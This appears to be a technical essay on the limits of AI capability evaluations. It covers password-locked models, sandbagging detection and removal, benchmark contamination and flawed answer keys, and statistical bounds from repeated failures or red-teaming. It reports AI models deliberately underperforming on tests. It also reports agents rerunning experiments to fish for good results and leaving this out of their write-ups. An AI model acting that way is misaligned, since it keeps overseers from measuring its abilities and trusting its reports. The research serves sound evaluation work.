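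The estimate covers only what the same kind of search would eventually find. It excludes changes of tone, which do not break down into fragments, and new tools. The method also assumes that the missing fragments have about as much effect as the extended curve implies. Spangher and colleagues tried to estimate the chance that a missing fragment has an exceptionally large effect, but the calculation failed. A password is such a fragment, since it is nearly impossible to find by searching and may have more effect than all the others combined.

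Evaluators could apply the same idea to two teams. If one team finds 20 useful techniques and another independently finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are missing. If both teams learned their techniques from the same places, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

### Testing the search on a planted ability

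A planted ability gives researchers a target score to compare the search with. Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models in 2024 for this purpose. They trained each model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained the password, and then tried to recover the ability without it. A common measure of success is

share of the gap recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

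If a model scores 10% without the password and 90% with it, a method that raises the locked model's score to 82% has recovered 90% of the gap and missed eight percentage points.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested the locked models on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining what is wrong with code. Training on good solutions brought the models close to their password scores on everything except the explanations. When answers were long, training on one solution often recovered most of the ability, but multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Locked models trained on a mediocre model's solutions outperformed that model but often stayed far below their password scores, however many solutions they trained on.

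Reinforcement learning worked less reliably. It recovered most of the programming ability when the locked model's weak answers included some successes. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, an old model with a billion parameters, because Pythia-1B is so bad at mathematics that there were few right answers to reward. When the locked model produced words at random, there were no right answers to reward.

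*The Elicitation Game* extended the comparison to hidden abilities that are harder to recover. Its circuit-broken models are password-locked models given further training that disrupts their activations when the password is missing. According to Le and colleagues' summary, prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the activations, failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked.

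In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) added random noise to models' parameters. An ordinary model gets worse as the noise increases, but they found that a model trained or told to underperform may improve, probably because the noise disrupts the underperformance while leaving much of the ability intact. In one setting, noise restored the full performance of Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion parameters.

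Le and colleagues then compared several methods on 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using multiple-choice science questions. Their own method, grafting, sets one component of the activations to the value it has when the model answers honestly.

| Method | Average share of the gap recovered, lowest to highest of the 11 models |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 90% to 103% |
| Grafting | 94% to 101% |
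| Setting the same component to zero | 6% to 101% |
| Random noise in the parameters | 0% to 3% |

A share above 100% can come from chance or from a password score that is below the model's best. Grafting needs no further training, and two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged examples were enough to set it up. Evaluators therefore need to get a few honest answers, which may be the hardest part with a real model.

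The noise result is hard to reconcile with Tice and colleagues' claim that their signal appears reliably across models and types of sandbagging. An evaluator who had checked noise injection only on models where it worked would have missed almost everything in these 11 models.

Fine-tuning also failed on a circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built. No method they tried recovered more than 19% of the gap, although the model still did almost as well as the original when given the password. They had earlier endorsed the view that editing a model's parameters or activations gives an upper-bound estimate of what it can do, but for this model that estimate would have been far too low.

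The scoring rule can also make recovery look better than it is. On a circuit-broken model released with *The Elicitation Game*, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues scored only which answer letter the model favoured, but the figure was 35% when the model also had to write coherent text.

A method that recovers 95% of a planted ability may recover a smaller share of what a real model can do. If the real model scores 35%, its remaining gap could be zero or 60 points, since nobody has a password score to compare it with. Stress tests still help evaluators estimate a method's sensitivity, the probability that it succeeds when the ability is present. Evaluators need that figure to interpret a failure.

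### When the model has a stake in the result

A Gaussian trial state has the same average energy no matter who computes it or why, but a model's answers may depend on whether it seems to be under test and on what the test will decide. Deliberate underperformance of this sort is called sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues describe two ways it could arise. A developer might train a model to look safe to auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions, or a model with aims of its own might hold back.

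Sandbagging can only reduce a score, so the score remains a lower bound on the model's ability. But sandbagging makes a long series of failures weaker evidence that the ability is missing. Ordinary obstacles, such as a confusing prompt or a missing tool, are unrelated to the evaluators' purpose, so a varied search has a fair chance of getting round them. A sandbagging model might fail under every method that it recognises as a test. A hundred such failures would have a single cause, so they would provide little more evidence about the ability than one failure does.

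Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether evaluators could recognise sandbagging. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests, and three were harmless but had odd habits that might look suspicious. The other team did not know which models were sandbagging, or how many. Without training the models, it classified only one correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly suspecting all three harmless ones. With training, it classified two correctly, still fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

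Yet recovering a hidden ability was much easier than identifying which models had one. Prompting was unreliable, but training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored every sandbagging model's full performance. The same training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. An evaluator who wants a lower bound on the trained model's ceiling can use the higher score without knowing why the earlier one was lower.

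Researchers have also tried to identify sandbagging with probes, simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's activations. Taylor and colleagues found probes more useful than reading transcripts, but the probes raised false alarms. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that probes work differently across models and generalise poorly across kinds of deception. For now, evaluators cannot rely on a negative probe result to rule out sandbagging.

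### When training removes underperformance

Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (Redwood Research, 2025) examines what evaluators have to assume when they use fine-tuning to remove sandbagging. Clymer calls the result of a capability evaluation an upper bound, whereas Barnett and Thiergart call it a lower bound. They disagree less than these terms suggest, because Clymer's upper bound holds only if the elicitation worked, which he treats as a messy empirical question.

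Training can correct only the underperformance that occurs during training, so for it to help with a model that holds back on the test tasks, the model must also hold back on some training tasks. Clymer imagines ten dangerous tasks split at random, five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task and that task is in the test half, training has nothing to correct.

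Two experiments support this. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on one branch of mathematics and recovered their ability in the others, which had the same lock. Training on an unlocked subject was not very effective. Taylor and colleagues also failed to remove sandbagging when they trained models on tests where the models were already doing their best.

Training must also favour answers better than those the model already gives. Training a model to imitate human solutions does not reward it for exceeding them, even if it could. Human grading has a similar problem if the graders cannot tell the model's best work from something slightly worse. The best approach for a model may also not be one a person would demonstrate. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did.

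Some evidence suggests that imperfect supervision can be enough to overcome sandbagging. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested models on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, and found that training with weak supervision reliably brought out their abilities when it combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* notes that the tasks were short and that the sandbagging came from narrow training, which may make it easier to remove. The approach also depends on the model being unable to tell training from real use.

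Finally, the training has to remove the behaviour it penalises. Clymer expects supervised fine-tuning to do this fairly easily in many cases, because stopping holding back is a simple change that improves the model's answers across the training set. But the evaluators may have too few examples. Rare underperformance may also survive because it hardly affects the average training error, though one rare success could matter a great deal in a risk assessment.

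Some abilities may be hard to reach by training. Clymer describes a future model that can learn from a month of experience, but whose developers know how to train it only over much shorter periods. They could not use training to make it show what it can learn in a month. Reinforcement learning is also limited because it can reward only the approaches the model tries. Clymer suggests that people propose approaches and check that the model carries them out competently.

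### What a stress test cannot settle

Researchers can test these assumptions on planted abilities. Clymer recommends doing so with several kinds of sandbagging, but warns of three limits. One is that developers create the underperformance in these tests, and training might remove it more easily than underperformance that arose by itself. Clymer thinks success on a few very different examples would largely answer this worry, because the general argument for fine-tuning does not depend much on how the underperformance works.

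Later evidence, and some earlier evidence, is mixed. Greenblatt and colleagues compared small models that learned the lock from the start of training with others that acquired it through later fine-tuning. The first group needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though the total was still small. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to fail whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, with no password. Grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the gap when the answer was a single choice, but failed in three of four runs when the models wrote their answers freely.

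How well grafting works also depends heavily on what caused the underperformance. Settings that Le and colleagues derived from school science questions recovered withheld knowledge of hazardous biology, so the subject hardly mattered. But settings derived from a model instructed to underperform recovered almost nothing from a model trained to underperform. An evaluator facing naturally occurring sandbagging would not know which artificial version it resembled.

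A model might also sandbag the stress test. Evaluators who want to know whether it could resist their training have to get it to try, and a poor performance could again mean either inability or unwillingness. The test then depends on the kind of elicitation it was supposed to check.

The last limit concerns abilities that nobody has yet observed. Researchers know what a password-locked model can do because they can enter the password and see. If no one has ever seen a model use an ability, researchers cannot hide it behind a password, set a target score for it or measure how much of it a method recovers. Physicists take a similar risk when they calibrate the V-score on systems they can solve and apply it to systems they cannot. But they can also compute a lower bound on E0, which remains valid even if the calibration does not carry over.

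## Checking that a success counts

Luck or an unrepresentative set of tasks can push a measured score above the ceiling. The score can also be too high because the scoring rule may give points for something other than the ability. This raises the ceiling under that rule too, so the bound still holds but doesn't describe the ability. More testing on new tasks deals with luck, but evaluators usually have to read the model's work to find out what earned the points.

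### Answers the model already had

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. The model gets a description of a bug and has to fix the code, and hidden tests check the fix. The original fixes are public too, so a model may have seen them in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only its ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these required a parameter called edit_only, which the description never asked for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the project's later release notes.

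A model can also find the answer during the test. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) describes a study by the coding-tool maker Cursor on a related benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of its successes, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the repair from the web or from the project's record of past changes. When Cursor blocked both sources, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved repairs had accounted for about 55 of the original 87.1 points, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. A copied answer is therefore weak evidence of whether the model could have solved the task itself. The 73.0% may still include repairs that the model remembered from training.

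Sometimes the leaked information is an idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models can invent a method for training other models. Epoch compared the models' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement once Epoch compared the methods at equal running times and excluded gains that did not come from the method itself. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

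Newer models came out before Epoch had finished, and their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its account of the work left out SDPO, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Owen and Bye conclude that most of the score came from memory. Astra's result is therefore a lower bound on its ability to implement a known method, and is almost no evidence of whether it could have invented one. Knowing the idea was not enough for Astra to match the original paper's result.

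Epoch could easily see the leak here because it knew which paper to look for. For most tasks, the safest protection is material that did not exist when the model was trained. The evaluators of the invented Larch 2 did this by generating new programs.

### Points for something else

A model that uses the scoring rule to improve its answers may learn the rule's mistakes. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in the design of RNA, a chain molecule that folds as its parts pair with one another. The task was to find sequences that fold into 60 target shapes, each with pairs that cross. No one made the molecules in a laboratory. A design counted as a success if a computer program predicted that it would fold into the right shape, and the design procedure used the same program to improve its sequences.

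By that program's predictions, the procedure solved 43 of the 60 targets, but only one design passed when three prediction programs had to agree. To test whether the other programs were just too strict, Chen and colleagues compared the procedure with a conventional solver on the same 43 targets. Two of the procedure's designs and 26 of the solver's passed under a program that the procedure had never used. The researchers also looked for something that could pass more often, because a check that nothing passes might be unable to detect success. About 29% of the apparent successes from two design procedures written by AI models held up under an outside program, compared with 9.5% for a procedure written by people. The three prediction programs share many of their physical assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent programs would be.

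Evaluators can copy two parts of this design by keeping one judge out of the search and finalizing the answers before that judge evaluates them. This prevents anyone from selecting answers because that judge rates them highly.

A rule may also give points for guessing. Someone who knows 20 answers on a test of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 80 will get about 40 right. The expected score is K + (100 − K)/4, where K is the number of answers known, so someone who knows nothing should score about 25. Chen and colleagues ran a comparable check on their own system and found that 84% of its main advantage came from targets that a random sequence already solved.

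*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) makes guessing nearly useless. It contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and asks for numerical answers where possible. One problem originally asked for a general formula for the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a solid. The final version asks for the rate at two particular masses, written in scientific notation. A model is very unlikely to get both numbers right by chance, and evaluators don't have to decide whether two differently written formulas are equivalent.

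Help hidden in the scaffold is harder to spot, because the model did take part. The very small language model found nine planted flaws with handcrafted tools, but without those tools it found none that a crash could confirm. Evaluators can measure the scaffold's share by replacing the model with something trivial. Suppose Larch 2's scaffold solves 12% of the programs when random inputs replace the model's suggestions. Then the model added 23 points to its score of 35%. The 35% is still a valid result for the model and scaffold together, which is what an attacker would use. It is misleading only if the evaluators credit all of it to the model. *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 paper on benchmark design, advises designers to measure "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon".

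### The best of twenty

Suppose evaluators try 20 scaffolds that are all equally good, each with a true success rate of 30%, and run each on 50 tasks. By chance, the measured scores will spread around 30% with a standard deviation of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points

The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed results is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is about 30 + 1.87 × 6.5, or 42%. If 30% is the best that any permitted procedure can do, the top scaffold appears to exceed that ceiling by 12 points, even though it is no better than the others and nobody has cheated.

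The usual margin of error does not correct for reporting the best of 20 scaffolds. A one-sided 95% lower bound is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. For 21 successes in 50 tasks (42%), the bound is 30.1%, slightly above the true rate of 30%. A single scaffold with that true rate gets 21 or more successes only 4.8% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 20 such scaffolds does so is 1 − 0.952²⁰, or about 62%. Evaluators who report the best scaffold's lower bound would therefore overstate its true rate more often than not.

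If all 20 scaffolds run on the same 50 tasks and do well on the same ones, their scores rise and fall together, and luck gives the winner less of an advantage. The whole set of tasks may still be easier than usual, which would raise every score.

The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of tasks and report its score on another. The second set played no part in the choice, so the luck that made this scaffold the winner doesn't carry over. On average the score drops back to 30%. How much the evaluators can then claim depends on the number of new tasks:

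| New tasks | Successes at 30% | One-sided 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | about 20% |
| 200 | 60 | about 25% |
| 1,000 | 300 | about 28% |

With 60 successes on 200 new tasks, they can report with 95% confidence that the ceiling is at least 25%, which is lower than 42% but valid.

The bound is one-sided because a claim about the ceiling needs only a lower limit. Larch 2 solved 42 of 120 new programs, which gives a two-sided 95% interval of 27% to 44%. That interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, and putting the whole 5% at the lower end raises the lower bound to 28%. Testing on new programs mattered more than this choice, because if all 12 combinations had a true rate of 35%, the best of them would have scored about 4.5 points too high on the 300 programs used to compare them.

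When there are no new tasks, the evaluators can demand stronger evidence from each scaffold. If they allow each of the 20 a 0.25% chance of error, the total chance of error is at most 5%. For 21 successes in 50, the lower bound becomes 23%. This works only if they count everything they tried, including quick experiments that nobody wrote down.

The models in Epoch's test exploited the same effect. Owen and Bye report that both Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Evaluators who let an agent report its own best result therefore need the full record of its runs, because a new test set cannot correct for a choice the agent made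 on that set.

### Right answers marked wrong

Scoring can also mark correct answers wrong. The experts who supplied the problems in TheoPhysEval estimated that a typical one would take a leading specialist about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 with web access and 46 without it. Its score with web access was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, it turned out that the expert's own solution had a subtle error in each case, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

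Changing the answer key after seeing a model's answers was reasonable here, though it can look like special pleading. The experts corrected their own calculations, and the answers were too specific to match by coincidence. A wrong answer this specific would also rarely match a wrong key unless both came from the same mistake. But some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so shared mistakes are possible, and Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that answers leaked.

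They also found two problems whose wording did not specify a convention, and their answer key accepts the conventions that the agents used. The only problem that Astra failed with web access asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and its solution depends on interpreting the question's terms loosely. Each agent ran only once. If the 50 problems were a random sample from a larger collection, 49 successes would give a one-sided 95% lower bound of 91% on the success rate for the whole collection. The organisers got the problems from experts they knew, so even that bound is only a rough guide to performance in theoretical physics in general.

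Errors of this kind are common in programming. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one set of tests imported a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description.

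If none of those 82 tasks could be passed fairly, the highest fair score on the full 500 would be about 84%. The leading score at the time was 80.9%. We learn little about a model when it fails such a task, but a pass is suspicious, which is why passes on the 31 nearly impossible tasks helped expose the leak.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but less than five months later its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from projects' histories. Broken tasks lower the score and copied solutions raise it, but we can't assume that these errors cancel.

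Older tests have similar problems. Yue and Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that the answer the models shared was right in 61 of the resolved cases. The 63 wrong keys are 1.2% of the questions, which hardly matters for a model that scores 60% but matters a good deal when the leading models differ by a point. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a recent batch of benchmark reviews in which Epoch AI verified one benchmark, judged three flawed and had too little information about four.

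For a lower bound, the two kinds of error have different consequences. Marking right answers wrong lowers the score, so the bound remains true but is looser than it need be. Marking wrong answers right can make the bound false. Evaluators can estimate both rates by checking a random sample of successes and failures by hand, ideally without knowing how each was scored. If m is the share of right answers marked wrong and f the share of wrong answers marked right, then

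measured score = true score × (1 − m) + (1 − true score) × f

If m = 10% and f = 5%, a measured score of 35% corresponds to a true score of (0.35 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.05), or 35.3%, so the errors cancel almost exactly. But a measured score of 6% corresponds to a true score of only 1.2%. When true successes are rare, a small rate of false ones can account for nearly all the measured successes. This matters for dangerous abilities, where a few successes may be the only evidence that a model has the ability. Evaluators can usually check every one of them.

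### Solving one case and solving them all

Even a real success may show less than it seems to. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a list. A typical model gave the exact number almost every time up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Fable 5 counted correctly up to 317 items, apart from a few slips. An evaluator who tested it on lists of up to 300 items would have seen almost no errors and might have concluded that it could count lists of any length.

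The limit also depended on details that would make no difference to a person. One model counted the letter a up to 89 when the letters were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs. Turning on the models' reasoning mode did not raise the median limit across 77 matched comparisons. A counting program may not help much either if the model has to pass it the list. The two models that Dai and Fan asked to copy such lists into a tool made errors beyond a few hundred items.

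These errors were easy to find once someone tried longer lists. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove that errors can also lie where no feasible amount of testing is likely to find them. They consider a model that gives a right or wrong answer to each of 2ⁿ possible inputs, which are all the strings of n zeros and ones. An evaluator may test T inputs, choosing each one in the light of earlier results, and then has to estimate the total number of wrong answers to within M. The evaluator sees only the answers and whether they are right, which makes this a black-box test. The theorem is that if

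T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ / 4

then no method of testing succeeds with a probability of at least two thirds for every model in the class they consider.

The proof uses a fair coin toss to choose between two models. On heads, the model is perfect. On tails, it is wrong on a randomly placed block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs and right everywhere else. If the evaluator's tests miss the block, every answer is right in both cases, so the evaluator gives the same estimate for both. But the true numbers of errors are 0 and 2M + 1, and no estimate is within M of both. The tests hit the block with probability at most T(2M + 1)/2ⁿ, which is at most a quarter under the condition. So at least three quarters of the time, the tests miss the block and the estimate fails for one of the two equally likely models. The evaluator therefore fails at least three eighths of the time overall, which is more than the third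 that the guarantee allows.

Suppose a model adds two whole numbers, each below 2²⁰, or about a million. There are 2⁴⁰ pairs, roughly 1.1 trillion. Let M be 1,000, so the faulty model is wrong on 2,001 pairs. It might fail only when the first number is 730,114 and the second is between 5,000 and 7,000. The evaluator could run 137 million tests and still have at least a 75% chance of missing a block placed at random. Such a model can be simple, since it needs only the correct rule for addition and two comparisons to recognise the block, which is why Wu, Sima and Szpankowski can prove the result even for quite small circuits.

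Random testing can bound a model's average error rate, however the model works internally. If 1,000 randomly chosen sums are all correct, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.3%. But with 1.1 trillion sums, nearly 3.3 billion could still be wrong. That may be good enough for someone who adds random numbers, but it doesn't protect against an adversary who knows where the errors are, or someone who uses the same few inputs repeatedly and needs those to be right.

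Testing can certify more when the evaluator knows something about the model's structure. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski give the example of parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones in chosen positions is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the evaluator knows that the model computes some parity function, a wrong one has a 50% chance of passing each random test and less than a one in a million chance of passing 20. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a large language model does arithmetic. The proof shows that correct answers alone cannot rule out errors confined to small blocks, but not that real models have such errors.

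So whether success or failure is the conclusive result depends on the claim. An existential claim is that at least one case exists, and one case proves it. A universal claim covers every case, and one exception refutes it. Some claims about Larch 2 combine the two:

| Claim | What one result can do |
|---|---|
| Some permitted procedure can solve this program | A success proves it |
| No permitted procedure can solve this program | A success refutes it |
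| This scaffold always solves every program | A failure refutes it |
| Some permitted procedure always solves every program | No single result proves or refutes it |

In the last row, evaluators who succeed still haven't tested the other programs, and if they fail, they still have other procedures to try. They can prove that the ceiling is at least 28% by finding one good enough procedure. But the ceiling is an average over programs, so they also need a sample of programs and a confidence bound.

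A variational bound in physics is also an existential claim, because one trial state proves that some state has an average energy that low. A lower bound on E0, by contrast, is a claim about every state. Evaluators who worry about attackers are in a similar position to the physicist with a trial state, because an attacker may need only one exploit that works. A hospital that wants a model to calculate every drug dose correctly needs a claim about every case. A thousand correct doses don't prove that the next will be correct, but one wrong dose proves that the model doesn't meet the requirement, provided that someone has checked that the answer key was right.

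## What a run of failures can show

When evaluators write that a model "never" solved a task, they are describing their own runs, but readers may take the word as a prediction about everyone else's. Suppose the evaluators of the invented Larch 2 also test it on 120 hardened programs, using the best of their 12 combinations, and it solves none. These failures can support the conclusion that this combination succeeds on less than some stated share of hardened programs. Whether the evaluators can also conclude that no permitted procedure would do any better depends on how likely they were to succeed if Larch 2 had the ability, and the failures don't show that.

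### How often it could still succeed

If the combination solves a share p of hardened programs, the probability that it fails on every program in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings it down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n rule appears because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations, provided the series had more than 30 patients.

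| Trials without a success | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Larch 2's evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that this combination solves fewer than 2.5% of hardened programs. That bound may not be reassuring, since an attacker with 1,000 such programs could still expect to break into as many as 25.

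The 95% means the method would set the limit too low at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that Larch 2's rate is below 2.5%, which also depends on what the evaluators believed beforehand. If they considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible, their average estimate after 120 failures would be 0.8%. With the Jeffreys prior, another common starting point, it would be 0.4%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes that such supposedly neutral choices can lead to conflicting advice, and recommends using whatever real information is available.

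The same paper warns that a cautious upper limit can make later calculations less cautious. Suppose that none of 100 unaided people complete a task, and 6 of 100 people with an AI model do. Using the upper limit of 3% as the unaided rate would suggest that the model only doubles people's chances. But the true unaided rate could be one in ten thousand, in which case 6% would be a 600-fold increase.

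### What counts as one trial

The formula assumes independent trials. Suppose Larch 2's 120 programs come from 12 templates, ten from each, and the model always solves either all the programs from a template or none. The evaluators then have only 12 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 2.5% to 22%.

Usually the results within a group are only partly correlated. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 120 trials count as about 63 independent trials, and the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of roughly 4.8%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the correlation for the final figure.

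Evaluators also have to count successes and trials in the same unit. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model. Anthropic tested 328 harmful prompts and found four that drew a response worse than a fixed refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the report doesn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640, so readers can't work out from it how often a user would receive one.

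The limit also applies only to tasks like those in the test. If the only hardened programs Larch 2 can break are of a kind the generator rarely produces, we learn almost nothing from 120 failures about an attacker who looks for that kind. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users and found that the prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But those users were mostly ordinary people, and the prompts may be closer to what attackers write.

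Evaluators can extend the limit if they know how the two mixtures of tasks differ. If no kind of program is more than three times as common among an attacker's targets as in the test, the success rate on those targets is at most three times the test rate, or 7.5% for Larch 2. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski use a more refined version of this reweighting to estimate a model's average performance in many settings from one sample. The number of tests needed grows slowly with the number of settings if the settings overlap heavily, but each setting needs its own sample if they have nothing in common.

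### Testing for absence

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no effect, and researchers reject that assumption if the data would be surprising under it. Failing to reject it does not show that there is no effect, since the study may have been too small to detect one. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) cites an estimate that around half of scientific papers wrongly report a non-significant result as showing no effect.

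*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) reverses the burden of proof. Evaluators choose a safety threshold p0 and start by assuming that the model's true success rate is at least that high. They conclude that it is lower only if so few successes would be improbable at a rate of p0. With a threshold of 1% and no successes in n trials, 0.99ⁿ must be at most 0.05, which takes 299 trials. Allowing for one success raises the number to 473.

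The larger test has more power, meaning it is more likely to clear a model whose true rate is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of producing no successes in 299 trials, and a 92% chance of producing at most one in 473 trials. Evaluators who plan a test that allows no successes may therefore fail to clear a model whose rate is low enough.

A test can also be too small to support a negative finding even if the model fails every attempt. A model with a true success rate of 1% will fail 50 times in a row 61% of the time, so 50 straight failures don't justify claiming a rate below 1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied, though the models may well lack the abilities.

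Their paper also describes a sequential test, which can save trials. Evaluators reassess the evidence after every trial and stop once it is strong enough in either direction. They set the stopping points in advance, because repeatedly checking an ordinary test and stopping at a result they like would raise the chance of a wrong conclusion. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the sequential test takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent.

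Evaluators need a stricter standard when they test many abilities at once, just as they did when picking the best of 20 scaffolds. With ten abilities, they can allow each test only a 0.5% chance of error, which raises the number of consecutive failures needed for each ability from 299 to 528. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) warns that such corrections can hide real risks. That warning concerns studies of whether AI increases people's ability to cause harm, where a correction makes an increase harder to establish. When evaluators test for the absence of an ability, the same correction makes it harder to declare a model safe.

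### How far a clean result should shift belief

An upper limit shows which rates are hard to reconcile with the data. Kaur asks how strongly a result favours one possible rate over another. Kaur's subject is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output, and a clean result is a set of prompts that draws none. The comparison is between a higher rate p and an acceptable rate half as large. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

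[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

This number, the likelihood ratio, is 0.77 for rates of 0.001 and 0.0005 and 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test. Someone who started with even odds would still give the higher rate a probability of 44%. The result shifts belief so little because it is likely at both rates, with a clean result happening 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% at the lower.

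A clean result is much more informative if the rates are 1% and 0.5%. In that case, 458 prompts without a harmful output shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. Kaur therefore argues that safety benchmarks can be quite good for common kinds of harm, though almost useless for rare ones, and rejects the view that they are close to worthless.

The same calculation shows how much a single harmful output matters. For 520 prompts, the table gives the factor by which each result changes the odds.

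| Rates compared | No harmful output | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 towards the lower rate | 6.8 towards the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 towards the lower rate | 1.8 towards the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 towards the lower rate | 1.5 towards the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 towards the lower rate | 1.95 towards the higher rate |

The two results carry equal weight when the higher rate is about 0.00133. Above that, a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed harm, and below it the reverse is true. Above about 0.00267, both results favour the lower rate. At a rate of 1%, for instance, we would expect about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one suggests that the true rate is lower.

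How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay should require a likelihood ratio of 0.01. By Kaur's figures, this takes 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. The largest of the paper's eight test suites has 2,100 prompts.

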